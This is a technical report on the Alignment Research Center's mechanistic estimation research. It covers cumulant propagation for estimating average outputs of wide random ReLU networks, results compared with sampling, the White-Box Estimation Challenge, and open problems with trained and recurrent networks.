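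ARC expects the explanation to be in a formal language and does not require that people understand it. It could be as long as the network itself and just as incomprehensible. Such an explanation would fail two of the standards described earlier, that the description be short and that a person be able to follow it. It comes closer to the standard of derivation from laws, though the result is an estimate, not a strict deduction.

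ARC believes the principle because, in its view, a large enough deviation from a simple estimate can't be an accident. For example, a logical circuit might output 1 when "x₁ and x₂" and "x₂ and x₃" are both true, where each x is true half the time. Each condition holds a quarter of the time, so if they were independent, the circuit would output 1 in a sixteenth of cases. The correct figure is an eighth, because both conditions use x₂. Given an explanation that identifies this shared input, the estimator can correct its answer without testing the circuit.

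Sometimes part of a circuit's behaviour is accidental. A circuit might have a hundred inputs but depend on only ten of them, and there might be no deeper reason why it outputs 1 for 49% of the 1,024 possible combinations of those ten. The explanation then identifies the ten inputs, and the estimator checks the combinations one by one. Sampling would need about 10,000 runs to tell 49% from 50% with reasonable confidence.

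One reader objected in the comments that ARC was comparing itself with only the simplest kind of sampling. Statisticians have better methods, such as importance sampling, which draws more samples from the inputs that matter most. An ARC researcher replied that these methods do better by using the structure of the problem, which a mechanistic estimator can use too. The researcher added that we can treat the sophisticated sampling program as a new "network" whose inputs are its random choices, and apply the principle to that, but admitted that this argument is not quite conclusive. The reader answered that the benefit then comes from using structure, whether or not one samples. That seems right about accuracy, but it does not address ARC's other concern, that a network might behave differently on inputs nobody has tried.

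### One ReLU by hand

The simplest case needs no explanation string. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives a number x drawn from the standard bell curve (a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1), and let φ(x) = e^(−x²/2)/√(2π) be its density. Negative values of x contribute nothing, so the average output is

∫₀^∞ x·φ(x) dx = φ(0) = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399

The integral is easy because x·φ(x) is the slope of −φ(x). The average of the squared output is ½, since x² has an average of 1 and half of this comes from positive x. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average:

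½ − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341

If the input to a ReLU is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average output is μ·Φ(μ/σ) + σ·φ(μ/σ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and φ is the standard normal density.

We can now find the average output of the seven-number network for a standard normal input. Its first neuron receives x and averages 0.3989. Its second receives x − 1, which has a mean of −1, and averages 0.0833. The network's average output is therefore

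2·0.3989 − 3·0.0833 + 0.5 ≈ 1.048

We calculated this from the weights, without running the network on any inputs. Simple sampling would need about 470,000 random inputs to get a typical error of 0.001.

### Why later layers are harder

This method is exact for one hidden layer, because a weighted sum of normal inputs is normal. A second hidden layer receives the outputs of ReLUs, which are not normal and are usually correlated.

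A second-layer neuron might compute ReLU(a + b − 1), where a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x). Both a and b have mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. If we treat them as independent and their sum as normal, the formula gives an average output of 0.238. But a and b are not independent, since one of them is always zero. Their product is therefore always zero, and their covariance is 0 − 0.399² = −0.159. This reduces the variance of the sum from 0.682 to 0.363, and the estimate falls to 0.153.

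The sum is also not normally distributed, because it equals |x|, which is never negative and has a long right tail. Correcting for this skewness raises the estimate to 0.165. The true value is 0.167, because |x| − 1 is positive only when x is above 1 or below −1, and each of these ranges contributes 0.0833.

| Properties used in the estimate | Estimated average |
|---|---|
| Means and variances | 0.238 |
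| Means, variances and covariance | 0.153 |
| All of these and skewness | 0.165 |
| True value | 0.167 |

Statisticians call these properties cumulants. The mean is the first-order cumulant, variances and covariances are second-order, and skewness and three-way relationships between different neurons are third-order. A normal distribution has no nonzero cumulants above second order, so the higher-order cumulants measure how far the neurons' values are from normal.

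### Cumulant propagation

ARC's method, cumulant propagation, carries a list of cumulants through the network, layer by layer. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, set out its steps. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a fully connected network like most of those in this report.) In the version that tracks cumulants up to the second order, they are:

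1. Start with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlations.
2. At each layer of weights W, update the means μ to Wμ and the table of covariances Σ to WΣWᵀ. This step is exact, because it is linear.
3. At each layer of ReLUs, pretend that the weighted sums are normal and calculate the mean and variance of each neuron's output with the one-neuron formulas.
4. Multiply the covariance of each pair of different neurons by the probability that the first is active and the probability that the second is active.
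5. Repeat the last three steps for each hidden layer. Then apply the output weights to the means and report the result.

Step 4 works well only if the correlations are weak. In the example above, x and −x have a covariance of −1, so the rule gives −¼ instead of the correct −0.159. In a wide network with random weights, the covariance of two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, where n is the width, so the error is much smaller.

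The higher-order versions handle ReLU's corner by replacing each activation function with the polynomial that fits it best where the neuron's inputs usually lie. They need more computation because the number of cumulants rises quickly with order. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 means and about 33,000 variances and covariances, but 2.8 million third-order cumulants and 183 million fourth-order ones. Wu and colleagues found a compressed form for the highest-order cumulants, which greatly reduces the computation that the third- and fourth-order versions need in wide networks.

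A neuron's variance does not shrink as the network gets wider, so the algorithm must treat cumulants that involve the same neuron more than once separately from the others. If it tracks cumulants up to an odd order, it must also keep one number that summarises the next order. Without these two adjustments, the error stopped falling as width increased, and the method performed worse than sampling.

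### Results for wide random networks

Wu and colleagues take a particular network, with weights drawn at random, and estimate its average output over normal inputs. (Infinite-width theory usually works the other way round, fixing the input and averaging over the random weights.)

Running a network of width n takes about n² operations per layer, so sampling to an accuracy of ε takes about n²/ε² operations. The researchers prove that their best algorithm needs only about n/ε², which is n times fewer. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, a large enough width, polynomial activation functions, and a target for the squared error no larger than about 1/n². The researchers believe the proof can be extended to non-polynomial activations such as ReLU and GELU, but they have not shown this. The accuracy is an average over random networks, so the error on a particular network could be larger.

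The experiments used ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers. At width 256 and with equal computation, the best versions of the method had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller for networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. GELU and tanh gave similar results to ReLU.

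As the theory predicts, the error fell roughly as 1/nᴷ when the researchers tracked cumulants up to order K. But it also grew roughly as the number of layers to the power K, whereas sampling does not get less accurate with depth. The method did poorly in narrow networks, where tracking more cumulants could make it worse. The comparison with sampling counts arithmetic operations, not running time. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of the paper, reports that the algorithms are often slower than sampling in practice because nobody has optimised the code.

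The advantage was larger for rare events. The researchers replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output became a small probability. With about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network, their algorithm estimated probabilities of roughly one in 570,000 with a typical error of under 30%. Someone who ran the network 5,695 times would probably never see such an event, and guessing zero would be more accurate on average than estimating the probability from those runs.

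Wu and colleagues measured the accuracy of their estimates by running each network on about 17 billion random inputs, so the evidence that these a priori estimates work for ReLU is a posteriori.

### Random products

ARC has found similar methods for some problems outside neural networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes three problems in which the quantity to average is a product of many random factors:

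- the probability that every neuron in a random ReLU layer is active
- the number of ways to satisfy a random list of "or" clauses
- the permanent of a random table of zeros and ones, which counts the ways to pick a 1 from each row without using any column twice

The method starts with one factor and multiplies in the others one at a time. Each multiplication makes the expression more complicated, so the algorithm simplifies it before going on, keeping the parts most likely to affect the final average. ARC roughly matched or beat sampling on the first two problems, but is further behind on permanents.

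The second problem uses the same kind of clauses as the proof that verification is NP-hard. ARC's method doesn't contradict that proof, because it gives only approximate answers for typical random clauses.

### An attempt to replace the word "mechanistic"

ARC spent about six months of 2026 on a stronger conjecture that might have given it a formal substitute for the word "mechanistic". The squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/N, so the sum of these errors over N = 1, 2, 3, … grows without limit, like 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …. ARC conjectured that there is always a mechanistic estimator for which this sum is finite, which would make it slightly better than sampling. Researchers, or AI systems working for them, could then have searched for mechanistic estimators by looking for this property.

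The conjecture is very probably false. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported on 4 December that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to a closely related version. They verified the counterexample with the proof checker Lean. They are confident that it does not refute the matching sampling principle, and it made them only slightly less hopeful about it. The formal property would have been an imperfect substitute anyway, because some refined sampling methods have it without being mechanistic.

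Without a definition, people can disagree about whether an estimator that matches sampling counts as support for the principle. Cumulant propagation is a clear case because it doesn't use test runs.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning contests, invited the public to improve on ARC's algorithms. Entrants received the weights of random ReLU networks and had to estimate the average output of each neuron in the last layer. AIcrowd notes that these averages have no closed form, and the organisers scored entries against averages from many runs. Entries could use any method, including sampling, within a fixed limit on arithmetic operations.

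The Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledged in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that its methods break down as networks get deeper, but it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. In the first main phase, however, the best methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling", according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. That phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons, and the budget was enough for roughly 65,000 runs of each.

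*A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey that one participant posted on the contest forum, reports that an entrant found ARC's third-order method had a 46-fold advantage over sampling in networks with 4 layers but only a 1.3-fold advantage in those with 32, where it was also unstable. Small errors in the estimated means neither grow nor fade between layers, so they add up over all 32.

Several teams combined the two approaches. One team used a quick analytic pass to sort neurons into those that were almost certainly inactive, those that were almost certainly active, and the rest. The team could then treat the first group as zero and the second as linear, and use its samples on the uncertain neurons. The survey covers only methods that entrants chose to publish, so it leaves out the most accurate entries, whose creators published nothing.

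For the second phase, the organisers switched to networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, partly to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026.

The first-phase results are evidence against the practical value of ARC's current methods for deep networks. They are weaker evidence against the matching sampling principle, because a good estimator could exist even if contestants didn't find one in six weeks.

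Before the contest, a reader commenting on the paper's summary asked whether ARC could automate the search for better algorithms, but doubted that a program would be useful if it scored well without any theory behind it. ARC replied that researchers could probably learn something from any algorithm that was accurate enough, though this remained to be seen. The contest partly tested that idea, and entrants could use language models.

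### Trained, narrow and recurrent networks

ARC has succeeded only with wide neural networks that have random weights and so have not learned anything. It compares its plan to a proof by induction, in which random networks are the base case and the inductive step is to update the estimate each time training changes the weights. ARC expects the inductive step to be much harder.

Training can create patterns that low-order cumulants don't capture. Suppose two neurons independently output 1 or −1 at random, and a third outputs their product. The covariance between any two of the three is zero, yet the product of all three is always 1. Strong patterns of this sort are unlikely in a wide network with random weights, but training may produce them if they lower the loss. A trained network could contain many such patterns, each involving dozens of neurons, and an estimator cannot track every combination.

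ARC proposes solving this with an explanation that specifies which patterns to track. In the "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle, a second algorithm follows the training run from its random seed and builds up the explanation as the weights change. This algorithm may take at most about as long as training itself. ARC hopes that adding it would roughly double the compute needed for training, but it is a conjecture that such an algorithm always exists.

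This plan also makes the optimiser relevant again, because an algorithm that follows training has to track Adam's steps, including its running averages. The algorithm does not need a formula for the path of the weights, because it can use the actual weights at each step. The result would therefore not be an a priori explanation from the specification.

The estimator also cannot check the explanation. If the training procedure tries many random networks and keeps one with an unusually high average output, the explanation can only include the high average as a claim, and the estimator has to accept it. ARC considers this acceptable because the principle would guarantee accuracy on average over training runs.

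Progress on trained networks has been limited to simple cases. In 2025, Alignment Research Center researchers reported a partial method for networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the output weights are trained. In 2026, Wu and colleagues used cumulant propagation to train a network with eight neurons per layer to imitate a random network with sixteen. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates became less reliable once the weights were no longer random.

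Wu and colleagues also list narrow networks and very deep ones as open problems, even with random weights. Another open problem is the kind of input that real systems receive. A bell curve has a formula, but nobody has one for the distribution of questions people ask a chatbot, which researchers know only through examples.

Recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step, are another unsolved case. ARC thinks interesting structure could arise in them even when their weights are random, because they can imitate any computer. One reader pointed out that Greg Yang had already shown that very wide random recurrent networks follow a simple statistical law. An ARC researcher replied that Yang's result describes what happens across all random networks for given inputs, whereas ARC needs the average over inputs for one given network.

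By ARC's standard, some very small trained networks remain unexplained. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers, with between 8 and 1,408 weights, that ARC trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest that ARC's researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 weights and did not succeed. Hilton cites the work on modular addition as an earlier attempt at full understanding, but doubts that the field is close to achieving it for the *AlgZoo* networks.

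The modular-addition transformer is hundreds of times larger than the 432-weight network, but researchers could describe its solution with a few sines and cosines. Nobody has found an equally simple description of the smaller network, and one may not exist.
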